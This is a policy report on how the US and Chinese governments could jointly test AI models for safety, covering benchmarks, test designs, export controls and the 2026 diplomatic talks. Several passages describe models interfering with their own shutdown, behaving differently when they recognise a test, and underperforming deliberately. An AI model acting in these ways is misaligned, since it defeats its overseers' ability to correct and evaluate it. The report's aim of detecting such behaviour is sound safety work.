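MLCommons, which wrote many of the network's prompts, has had trouble finishing a Chinese version of its own test. When it launched AILuminate in December 2024, it expected to add Chinese in early 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes a trial version in Simplified Chinese, but in mid-2026 MLCommons still listed Chinese as in development, while English and French were available.

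The trial covered fifteen systems without naming them. Of the thirteen models without extra protection, one was rated "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair". Both systems that could include additional safeguards were rated "Very Good". MLCommons defines these grades relative to a reference system. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many harmful answers as the reference, so a "Good" in Chinese and a "Good" in French need not represent the same level of danger. Chinese and American developers can be reluctant to let others compare their models. Tencent's Hunyuan, xAI's Grok and an Nvidia model met the criteria for inclusion, but their developers prohibited the testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results.

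Chinese organisations have built several test sets of their own, but have not always kept them current. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* checked on three of them in mid-2025:

- SuperCLUE-Safety, from a leading Chinese benchmarking group, appeared in September 2023. Its developers last added models in January 2024.
- Flames, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, tests whether a model's answers in Chinese fit human values. Its developers had not updated it since December 2023.
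- CAICT has published new results for its AI Safety Benchmark every quarter, but the scope has narrowed. The first round, in April 2024, included models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The round for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, in which a model invents facts.

According to ChinAI, "abandoned" is probably too harsh a word, since developers can still run the older tests themselves. But an old public test is a poor choice for a joint evaluation because models may have been trained on its questions. CAICT's first round would interest foreign institutes more than its later work on hallucination because it covered power-seeking, which bears on loss of control. The group behind SuperCLUE also released DSPSafeBench in December 2024, together with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It includes jailbreak prompts, which would be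 useful for joint testing, but the ministry's involvement could make foreign governments hesitate to adopt it.

Researchers have also produced test sets that cover Chinese and other languages together. *All Languages Matter* (2023), funded by Hong Kong's research council, introduced XSafety, the first multilingual safety benchmark. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that changing the prompt reduced ChatGPT's unsafe answers to non-English questions by 42%. ChatGPT also judged the answers, and the researchers acknowledged that its judgments were not entirely accurate. Those errors could account for part of any such improvement, so the results would be worth rechecking with rates that correct for them.

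### Which harms to test together

Political speech is the clearest example of a disagreement that better translation and grading would not resolve. Anthropic tests its models with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides of a political issue, and it counts a refusal to engage as a fault. Its Mythos 5.1 model refused 2.1% of them. A grader applying China's content standard might count some of those refusals as correct.

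Including political questions that American and Chinese graders judge differently would make a joint score unusable. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 prompts are political, and that two models perform identically on the other 800. One model refuses every political prompt and the other answers them all. If American graders penalise each refusal and Chinese graders penalise each answer, the model that answers will score 20 percentage points higher than the other in the United States and 20 points lower in China.

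A joint test set could instead divide harms by whether both countries want a model to prevent them. The table shows one possible division.

| Type of harm | Examples | Treatment in a joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Biological and chemical weapons, fraud, malicious hacking, child sexual abuse | Include, with one set of grading rules |
| Shared in principle, with different laws | Copyright, privacy, unqualified financial or medical advice | Include only requests that are harmful under the law of every participating country |
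| Contested | Criticism of governments, ethnic and religious policy, separatism, elections | Leave to each country's own tests |

This division would leave plenty to test. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already test for biological, chemical and cyber risks, as American and British institutes do. The Chinese trial of AILuminate had categories for weapons, violent crime, non-violent crime and privacy but none for political speech. Its categories for hate, defamation and advice on voting would need more negotiation.

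Broad categories would not keep politics out completely. A request for help with a fake charity is about fraud, but if the charity claims to support a banned religious group, a Chinese grader may be more concerned about the group than the money. The institutes could avoid this by screening individual prompts. For each prompt, they would write one answer that a model should give and one that it should not. Graders in both countries would judge the two answers without seeing each other's verdicts, and the institutes would keep the prompt only if everyone agreed. Half of the prompts should be written originally in Chinese and half in English, so that neither side is always working from a translation.

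Each government would probably want a veto over test prompts. The institutes should require governments to use their vetoes before any model is tested, so that none can wait for an embarrassing result and then reject the prompt as political. The institutes should also publish the number of vetoes in each category.

The institutes could publish a joint result as a score for named harms, such as fraud and hacking, without claiming that it covers everything. Each country could continue to test political speech and publish what it found. The main objection is that leaving political speech out of the joint test would let a heavily censored model earn a good safety score from a test with American backing, and CAISI has criticised the censorship in DeepSeek's models. Even so, a score for named harms would be more informative than a combined score whose meaning depended on who had graded it.

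Even if governments agree on a category, it may be hard to grade automatically. When Zhou and colleagues used a model to check whether translated prompts had kept their meaning, it often returned no verdict on chemical and biological requests. Of the 17 such requests that reached this stage, only three remained for analysis. Biological and chemical weapons may be the easiest subject for the two governments to agree on, but the institutes would probably need specialists who read both languages to grade the answers.

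## How two rival countries could test models together

If an American and a Chinese institute agreed on a set of questions, they would still have to decide which model to test, who runs the test and who sees the results. When each side gives less access, the arrangement is easier to accept but its results prove less. The table lists five designs, starting with the least intrusive.

| Design | What the two sides share | What stays secret | How someone could cheat | What the result would prove |
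|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of methods and terms | Definitions, test designs, lessons from failed tests | All models and results | Keep the best methods back | That both sides mean the same thing by a test |
| Parallel tests of one open-weight model | The protocol, questions and scores | Unreleased models and private test methods | Alter awkward results, though the other side can repeat the test | How that model behaves under the agreed conditions |
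| Each side tests its own models by a common protocol | The protocol and scores | The models | Test a safer version than customers get | What each side reports about itself |
| A third country or neutral body hosts the test | Scores, with models and questions going only to the host | Weights and questions, if the host's security holds | Submit a weakened model, or steal from the host | How the submitted model behaves, according to a body that neither side controls |
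| Inspection of the other side's unreleased models | Supervised access to a model before release | Whatever lies outside the inspected system | Hide a stronger model, or use the visit to spy | How the inspected model behaves, but not whether others exist |

### From shared terms to inspection

Exchanging methods has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that this was possible because both countries clearly benefited and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. A reliable way to stop an AI agent from editing its own shutdown script might meet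 both conditions.

Researchers already exchange ideas at this level. Since 2017, American AI safety papers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, though most have no foreign co-author. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus.

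If each country tests its own models under a common protocol, the results depend on both reporting honestly. As a check, each could let the other re-mark some of its transcripts. If an institute had changed 20 of 400 results from fail to pass, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 94% of the time. Re-marking would not reveal that a developer had given the testers a safer version of the model than its customers use. To detect that, the other country could put some of the same questions to the public service, if the developer lets foreigners use it.

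A neutral host would remove some of the need for the two countries to trust each other. The developer would load its model onto the host's machines, the rival country's institute would load questions that the developer had not seen, and only the scores would leave the machines. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of test environments that keep the test data private. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* goes further and proposes a neutral standards body and authorised auditors, who would certify models before release after testing them for dangers in cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control. Singapore is an obvious candidate to host such tests, since Chinese and Western-aligned evaluators have already met there for its red-teaming challenges. But any country hosting unreleased frontier models would need security good enough to keep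 out both countries' intelligence services.

On-site inspections would reveal the most, but countries are least likely to allow them. The Open Skies Treaty limited what inspectors could see by letting countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country below could check the aircraft first. Similarly, an AI inspection could let visitors run an agreed set of tests on equipment that the developer had checked, and take away only the scores. However, an aircraft can photograph a missile base that nobody mentioned, while inspectors in a laboratory have no comparable way to find a model that the company has not shown them.

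### A parallel test from protocol to publication

Parallel testing of an open-weight model is the best compromise for now, because it produces real results without requiring either side to trust the other. The example below is an illustration with invented results.

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute want to know how often an open-weight model interferes with its own shutdown. This is a good subject for a joint test because TC260's Framework describes the problem, Concordia AI has tested for it, and it has little to do with politics.

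Both institutes download the weights and compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. If the codes match, the two copies are identical. The institutes then write a protocol that fixes the software, the numerical precision, the tools the model can use, its initial instructions and whether it reasons before acting. They could start from Inspect, the British testing software that Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses.

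The institutes count the model as failing only if it changes, deletes or blocks the shutdown script and is still running after the operator's command. A program can check this from the state of the machine, which avoids most of the difficulty of grading across languages. Each institute writes 200 scenarios, half in Chinese and half in English. Because the weights came out before anyone wrote the scenarios, the developer cannot have trained this version of the model on them.

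The institutes also agree in advance to treat their failure rates as matching if they are within five percentage points of each other. If the true rate were 12%, two honest tests of 400 scenarios each would differ by more than five points at most about 3% of the time.

Each institute runs all 400 scenarios on its own computers. Before sharing their results, they exchange hashes of their results files. Neither can secretly change its figures after seeing the other's, because the altered file would no longer match its hash.

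| Run | Chinese institute | American institute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, limit of 30 minutes per scenario | 48 failures (12%) | 72 failures (18%) | 6 points |
| Second run, limit of 100 actions per scenario | 50 failures (12.5%) | 54 failures (13.5%) | 1 point |

The first results do not match. The two institutes exchange their logs and find that the American institute has faster chips, so the model could take more actions in 30 minutes and had more chances to find the shutdown script. Without the logs, a suspicious reader might have concluded that the Chinese institute had been lenient. The institutes replace the time limit with a limit on actions, run the test again and get almost the same rate as each other.

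They publish both runs, along with the code, the scenarios and the reason for the first difference. If they published only the second run, readers would not learn that the model interferes more often when it has more chances to act. They do not say whether a 13% failure rate is acceptable, because their governments may disagree.

This result would show that one version of one model, with particular tools, interferes with shutdown in about an eighth of these scenarios. It would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in a real company, and no evidence about the developer's next model. But a university in a third country could repeat the whole test, so nobody would have to rely on either institute's report.

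The institutes could also test the worst case by retraining the model to remove its safeguards. They should publish the scores but keep the retraining method private, because the method would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

### What rivals can share without arming each other

Some people object that sharing test methods could make a rival's models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which researchers found improved its performance on many tasks. This instruction helps evaluators find the limits of what a model can do, but some developers have since built it into their reasoning models. A test that measures a dangerous ability could also help a developer who wanted that ability, by showing whether each change to the model had worked.

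Bucknall and colleagues considered four dangers of cooperating on safety research. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assessed four kinds of work against these dangers: verification, protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluations.

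They judged verification and protocols the easiest areas for rivals to work on together. They use "verification" to mean checking a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. An evaluation is riskier because it can reveal something new about a model that its owner may not want a rival to know. Protocols are mostly written records of what both sides already know, such as what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about it.

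This was a reasoned assessment rather than an experiment. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, and a Chinese team might have worried about different secrets. The ranking is also weaker evidence against parallel testing than it seems, because Bucknall and colleagues find that the danger of a joint evaluation depends largely on its form. They think writing test questions together carries limited risk, while a joint exercise may require privileged access to models and testing systems. A parallel test of a public model needs no such access.

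The two countries also need to want the same tests. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed. Two of them then independently rated the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements through discussion.

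| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Poor reliability; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; models nobody can explain | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability |

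Both countries wanted standard tests before and after release, but the moderate rating for evaluations hides an important difference in what they wanted to test. The tests in President Biden's executive order on AI were meant to measure how much a model would add to someone's ability to build a chemical or biological weapon, beyond what they could find on the internet. CAICT tested for hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of its 2024 standard but removed the mention from a later draft.

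The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and both countries' approaches have changed since. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, although his administration issued its own order and memorandum on AI security in June 2026. Chinese evaluators now test for these dangers too, so the overlap on dangerous capabilities is probably greater than Siddiqui and colleagues found.

They recommend that the two governments discuss how to evaluate models for abilities that affect national security, and which results should count as critical thresholds. Governments can agree on what to test for without exchanging the tests, so this need not conflict with the advice to avoid sensitive evaluations. For biological weapons, for example, each side could keep its own questions secret and report only whether a model had reached the yellow or red zone. Standards bodies could work more openly on ordinary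 product safety, such as reliability.

### Xiao Qian's small steps and Cai Cuihong's conditions

Chinese scholars who favour cooperation want to start with limited exchanges like these. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that distrust makes a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She proposes joint or parallel scenario exercises, technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and work on shared terms.

A scenario exercise could also improve testing. Both governments would receive the same fictional report that an American company's AI agent was scanning hospital networks in Shanghai. Officials in each capital would decide separately what evidence they would need before treating the scanning as an accident. Evaluators could then check whether real agents keep records that would provide that evidence.

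By September Xiao had a more definite plan. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls for a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to discuss evaluation methods, testing before release and responsible release. Researchers could meet online or in third countries, where they could disagree openly without fearing that it would make future travel or academic exchanges harder. She criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions, and Beijing for asking for technical talks without publicly saying what it wants from them.

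Several Americans have proposed something similar. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that government experts regularly exchange views on how to assess models, without requiring concessions from either side. Red lines and limits on release would come later, if at all. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, suggested "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) also quotes James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China. He does not think arms control is a suitable model yet, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it.

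Cai Cuihong (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, sets firmer conditions. She supports common formats for evaluations, shared terms for risks and exchanges on testing methods, including red-teaming, but she wants reciprocity. She argues that China could not accept a system in which "one side writes the standards" and the other submits to inspection, or one that treats a single country's test results as an international standard. She also opposes using safety evaluation as a pretext for "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters".

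Her conditions would rule out inspection and probably most uses of a neutral host. They would not rule out a parallel test, since anyone can already examine published weights, but reciprocity would be a problem. The strongest American models are closed and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a programme limited to open weights would mostly test Chinese models. American institutes would learn a lot about models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, while Chinese institutes would learn little about the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

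One way to correct this is to test models in pairs. For every Chinese open-weight model, the institutes would also test an American one, and an American company would let the Chinese institute put the same questions to a closed model through its online service. The company would not have to hand over weights or training data, but it would have to let the institute publish what it found. Chinese companies already accept this kind of outside testing whenever they publish weights.

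### China's export controls and the open-weight route

This route depends on China continuing to allow open releases. In his July speech, Xi encouraged both open source and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), invited comments until 15 November. Until the final rules take effect, exporters must register before selling a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, and name the recipient and purpose.

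The draft would affect the designs for joint testing differently:

- The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Foreign institutes can therefore go on testing weights that Chinese companies have published.
- They do not cover foreigners' use of a model through an online service, even if the model contains restricted technology, as a commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua.
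- New open-source releases of restricted technology would get almost automatic licences, and so would joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards.
- Running a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export. A developer that sent unreleased weights to a neutral host would therefore probably need a licence.
- The draft would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software weaknesses.

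The ban and restriction on cyber technology matter most for testing, because cyber abilities are among those that foreign institutes most want to measure. A Chinese institute might be able to report how well a model writes attack code but not share the tools it used to test this. Both sides would probably want to keep such tools secret anyway. A joint cyber test could use flaws planted by the testers, or old flaws that software makers have already fixed.

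So far, the controls have not stopped open releases. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But registration gives officials advance notice of a transfer, and a licence requirement would let them delay one. Officials have also considered stricter limits. In July, they discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report.

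American rules could also hinder joint testing. In October, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry protested, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). CAISI belongs to a civilian department, so the organisers of any joint programme would need to confirm that the order allowed testing.

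### Easy to test, impossible to recall

Because anyone can download an open model, two rivals can both test it, but no one can recall it. If a parallel test found that such a model gave serious help with a biological weapon, the institutes could warn people but not withdraw the model. Tech Policy Press suggests that the United States make cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face refuse to host foreign open models that have not passed American safety tests. This would slow the spread of a dangerous model, but it would not affect copies already downloaded or websites in other countries.

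Open weights can also help in an emergency. According to Xiao, an open-source model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face in July. This is only one case, but it suggests that it would be a mistake to judge open releases only by what attackers could do with them.

The best time for a joint test is therefore just before the weights are published. A Chinese developer could give both institutes access through its online service, which the draft export controls would not restrict, and publish the weights only after the institutes had reported. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 came close to this, but its nine-day gap was less than half the time CAISI needed to assess the previous model. A joint test would require a longer gap or faster assessments.

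Online access would not let the institutes retrain the model, so they could not test the worst case until the weights were public. They could estimate it by removing the safeguards from the developer's previous model and measuring how much its dangerous abilities increased. The estimate would be rough, but the developer would have it in time to withhold the weights.

### Models that recognise a test

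Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it. Suppose a model interferes with shutdown in 4% of runs when it recognises a test and in 20% when it does not. An institute whose scenarios it recognises three-quarters of the time will report a rate of 8%, while one whose scenarios it recognises only a quarter of the time will report 16%. The numbers are invented, but two honest institutes could get very different results from the same model in this way.

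If both institutes ran identical scenarios, their results would agree but could both be wrong, because any flaw in the scenarios would affect both. It would be better for each to write some scenarios of its own and run the other's too. Open weights also help, because testers can examine the model's internal activity for signs of suspicion that don't appear in its answers, though these methods are imperfect.

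Both countries have the same interest in solving this problem. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said at the Brookings event that it would be a good subject for technical exchange, as would evaluating loss-of-control risks. He also asked how to build sandboxes that can contain the models. An exchange on either subject could improve testing in both countries without requiring them to limit their own development.

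### Secrecy, chips and the independence of testers

Secrecy law is a more serious obstacle to inspection than to parallel testing. China's draft export rules would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive state data, and from agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). No American agency would open its equivalents to China either. The two sides can leave these systems out and test commercial models. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao works, recommends that both countries mark out the areas where cooperation is impossible and then not keep adding to them. The second step may be harder, since officials can describe almost any frontier model as a matter of national security.

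American chip controls are both a practical and a political obstacle. They may leave Chinese testers short of computing power, but a parallel test needs little. If each of 400 runs produced 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), the total would be 40 million tokens. A server generating 1,000 tokens a second would finish in about 11 hours. Retraining a large model to remove its safeguards would take more computing power, though much less than training one from scratch.

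The political obstacle is harder to remove. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) treats chips as the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in talks on AI. In May, Washington had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, but its rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which increased China's worries about tampering. At the time, Bessent was promising that the two countries would agree on best practices for AI. Brookings proposes keeping talks on export controls separate from the exchange on testing. This is sensible because a dispute over chips would otherwise stop work that benefits both countries, but Beijing may not agree.

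Finally, Americans may doubt that any Chinese tester is independent, given the testers' ties to the state or to developers. Chinese developers can object that CAISI belongs to the government of their main rival. In a parallel test of open weights, independence matters little to the measurements, because each side can repeat the other's. It matters more to the choice of what to test and publish, so the institutes should announce each test in advance and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are. Doubts about independence are harder to answer with closed models, and a government would be unwise to base an important decision on scores that only the other side could check.

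## The China–US dialogue on AI

Testers can examine published weights without permission, but only governments can set up an official warning system for AI accidents or order a company to open an unreleased model to testers. Chinese and American officials held one formal round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then none for two years. During 2026 they announced a dialogue and an incident channel, but by early December they had published no rules for either.

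### Geneva and the two-year gap

The United States sent technical experts to Geneva, while China sent diplomats whose main concern was American export controls. Each side raised matters that the other's delegates could do little about, since technical experts cannot lift export controls and diplomats can seldom explain how a laboratory tests its models.

Xiao notes that the world's two leading AI countries held no formal talks on AI for two years after Geneva, while accidents involving frontier systems became more common. Biden and Xi did agree in Lima, six months after Geneva, that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A summit can produce a one-sentence agreement like that, but officials need regular meetings to work out a testing method or an alert procedure.

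Experts outside government kept talking. The thirteenth round of one unofficial dialogue brought more than 30 people to Dubai in November 2025, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (2025), where Xiao works. Da Wei, the centre's director, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, both spoke. The participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side meant by "loss of control". These questions came up again when the governments resumed their talks, so the officials had some groundwork to draw on.

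### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Bessent was the first to say publicly that official talks would follow. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory. The following Tuesday, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Guo described its purpose more broadly, as making AI contribute to human progress and the common welfare.

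Bessent's aim is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' practice of openly releasing their models. Anyone, including a criminal group, can download the weights of a model from DeepSeek or Zhipu. To keep advanced models away from such groups, a protocol would have to restrict open releases, which Beijing had not agreed to do. A protocol that covered only closed models would mostly commit American companies to guarding their own weights.

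DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collected the views of specialists, who found the newly announced channels promising but uncertain. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that the talks would take place in September with Bessent leading the American side, but that officials had not settled the dates, participants or agenda.

The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a trade meeting. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, which met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early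 about threats.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. The headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) mentions the mechanism only after announcing a "first dialogue", so a hasty reader might not realize that the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva. In later statements, both governments also counted from New York when they referred to the "next" exchange.

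The advantage of putting AI into the trade talks is that Vice-Premier He and Bessent meet often and have direct access to their leaders, so they can get decisions that an expert group could not. But neither of them runs a body that tests models. The arrangement also makes progress on AI safety depend on trade relations. Either side could cancel a meeting about AI accidents over a tariff dispute, or demand a trade concession in return for a warning system that benefits both.

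### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of what the leaders agreed, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the Friday night, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

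| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

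The passages are otherwise so alike that the two sides must have worked from a common draft. The difference over the date is small but awkward, because an exchange in October would have satisfied the American version but not the Chinese one.

The difference over the name was deliberate. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the State Council kept to "AI" throughout. In September, Xinhua reported Trump's remarks using 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. In its November readout, it used 超级智能 (super intelligence) for Trump's remarks and the ordinary term for Xi's. Beijing is apparently willing to quote the American term without adopting it.

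The term "superintelligence" (SI) matters because it also defines the incident channel. Researchers generally use it for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. On that reading, an ordinary coding agent that damaged a hospital network would not cause an "SI incident". The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so it probably does not intend to exclude such cases. But an official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing alert could use the ambiguity as an excuse. The two sides could avoid the problem by defining an incident by what the system did.

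Xi said that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which was probably a reference to chip controls. He also wanted the talks on risks and benefits to continue. According to Xinhua, Trump agreed, but around the time of the summit he also said that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. That is a reasonable standard for a first meeting, but preventing escalation will depend on whether the groups convene.

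### What each side wanted from November

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the talks were meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

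This was more ambitious than his remarks in May, which were about keeping models away from non-state actors, but it was still an expectation, not an agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these areas of work.

The best indication of the Chinese agenda is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly "What China and the US will discuss on AI in November"), an article by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with state television. It cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that there had been very little time in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. The article suggests three directions for the talks. The two countries could first work out how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as serious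 loss of control. They could then agree on the scope and procedure for reporting incidents. Finally, they could place AI within their wider exchanges, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries.

| Topic | Bessent, 10 November | Account affiliated with state television |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about serious incidents | Yes | Yes, with binding requirements |
| Testing before release | Yes | Not listed |
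| Human judgment in command | Yes | Not listed |
| Classifying and grading risks | Not mentioned in reports of the speech | Yes, as the starting point |
| A voice for other countries | Not mentioned in reports of the speech | Yes |

Only incident alerts appear on both lists. But testing and grading complement each other more than the table suggests, because officials who compare tests will soon have to discuss which results are alarming. TC260's Framework already contains principles for grading risks, and the experts in Dubai had worked on tiers. Chinese officials could bring their grading scheme, American officials could bring their test methods, and together they could try both on the same hypothetical case.

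An exchange of best practices would be the least intrusive form of joint testing, but it could still be useful. For example, CAISI could explain how it checks whether a model has recognised a test, and a Chinese laboratory could describe how it detects deliberate underperformance. The governments would have to send people who do this work, and Bessent did not name any.

In a Caixin article after the Shenzhen summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri also argues that testing before release should come next. An incident alert helps only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This goes further than Bessent's best practices, which companies may ignore. Abiri says an idea that has become policy in Washington stands in the way.

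### Shenzhen and the missing round

Bessent had said the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Xi and Trump met there on the afternoon of 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that communication between their teams "must keep up" with the leaders' agreements, and that the two countries should act on what they had already decided. This could be a mild complaint about slow progress, although Chinese leaders often make such remarks. Xi spoke about AI only in general terms. Xinhua's account contains nothing about the incident channel, the testing exchange or a round of the AI dialogue.

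Vice-Premier He and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, were in the room. Cai had also attended the Washington talks. Cai was probably there as chief of staff both times, but his presence may matter because he also chairs the commission above the CAC and could tell the CAC to take part in technical talks.

The next day, Bessent gave CNBC his account of an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. He also said in the interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to Reuters. He does not mention a round of the dialogue in that report.

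It is therefore unclear whether the promised November round took place. News searches in English and Chinese found no report that it was held, no list of delegates and no outcome. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a date. On 24 November, the Caixin article still described the next dialogue as "set for November". Officials may still have met. The New York talks received only one sentence in a report on trade, so a short or private session could easily have gone unreported.

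The silence has at least three possible explanations. Officials may have met privately and chosen to say nothing until Miami. The round may have been delayed, which would be unsurprising because the summit took up much of the same officials' time. Or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised. The wording of the September statements allows this last explanation, because even a five-minute conversation about AI between the two presidents is an exchange of views. But it fits less well with the "round" promised for November in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

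If the leaders' conversation was the November exchange, it was a poor substitute for detailed talks. A president can endorse an incident channel but is unlikely to discuss details such as how many minutes officials should have to send an alert.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. In Washington, they promised to support each other as hosts of the Shenzhen and Miami summits, so both have reason to want a visible result. On AI, they could announce the outcome of the missing round if it has taken place by then, or set a date for it if it has not.

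### Inside the incident channel

The incident channel is the most concrete promise of 2026 and the easiest to misunderstand. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders who used that line agreed on what a missile was. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that China and the United States still lack shared criteria for when an AI incident warrants notice, and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

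| Question | What officials have said | What they have not defined |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | A serious incident involving a country's own models, according to Bessent | What counts as serious, and whether near misses count |
| Who sends it? | Either government | Which agency, and how it would learn of the incident |
| Who answers? | The other government | Which office, and whether someone is always on duty |
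| How quickly? | Promptly, according to Bessent | A deadline |
| What does it contain? | Nothing specific | Which technical details to share |
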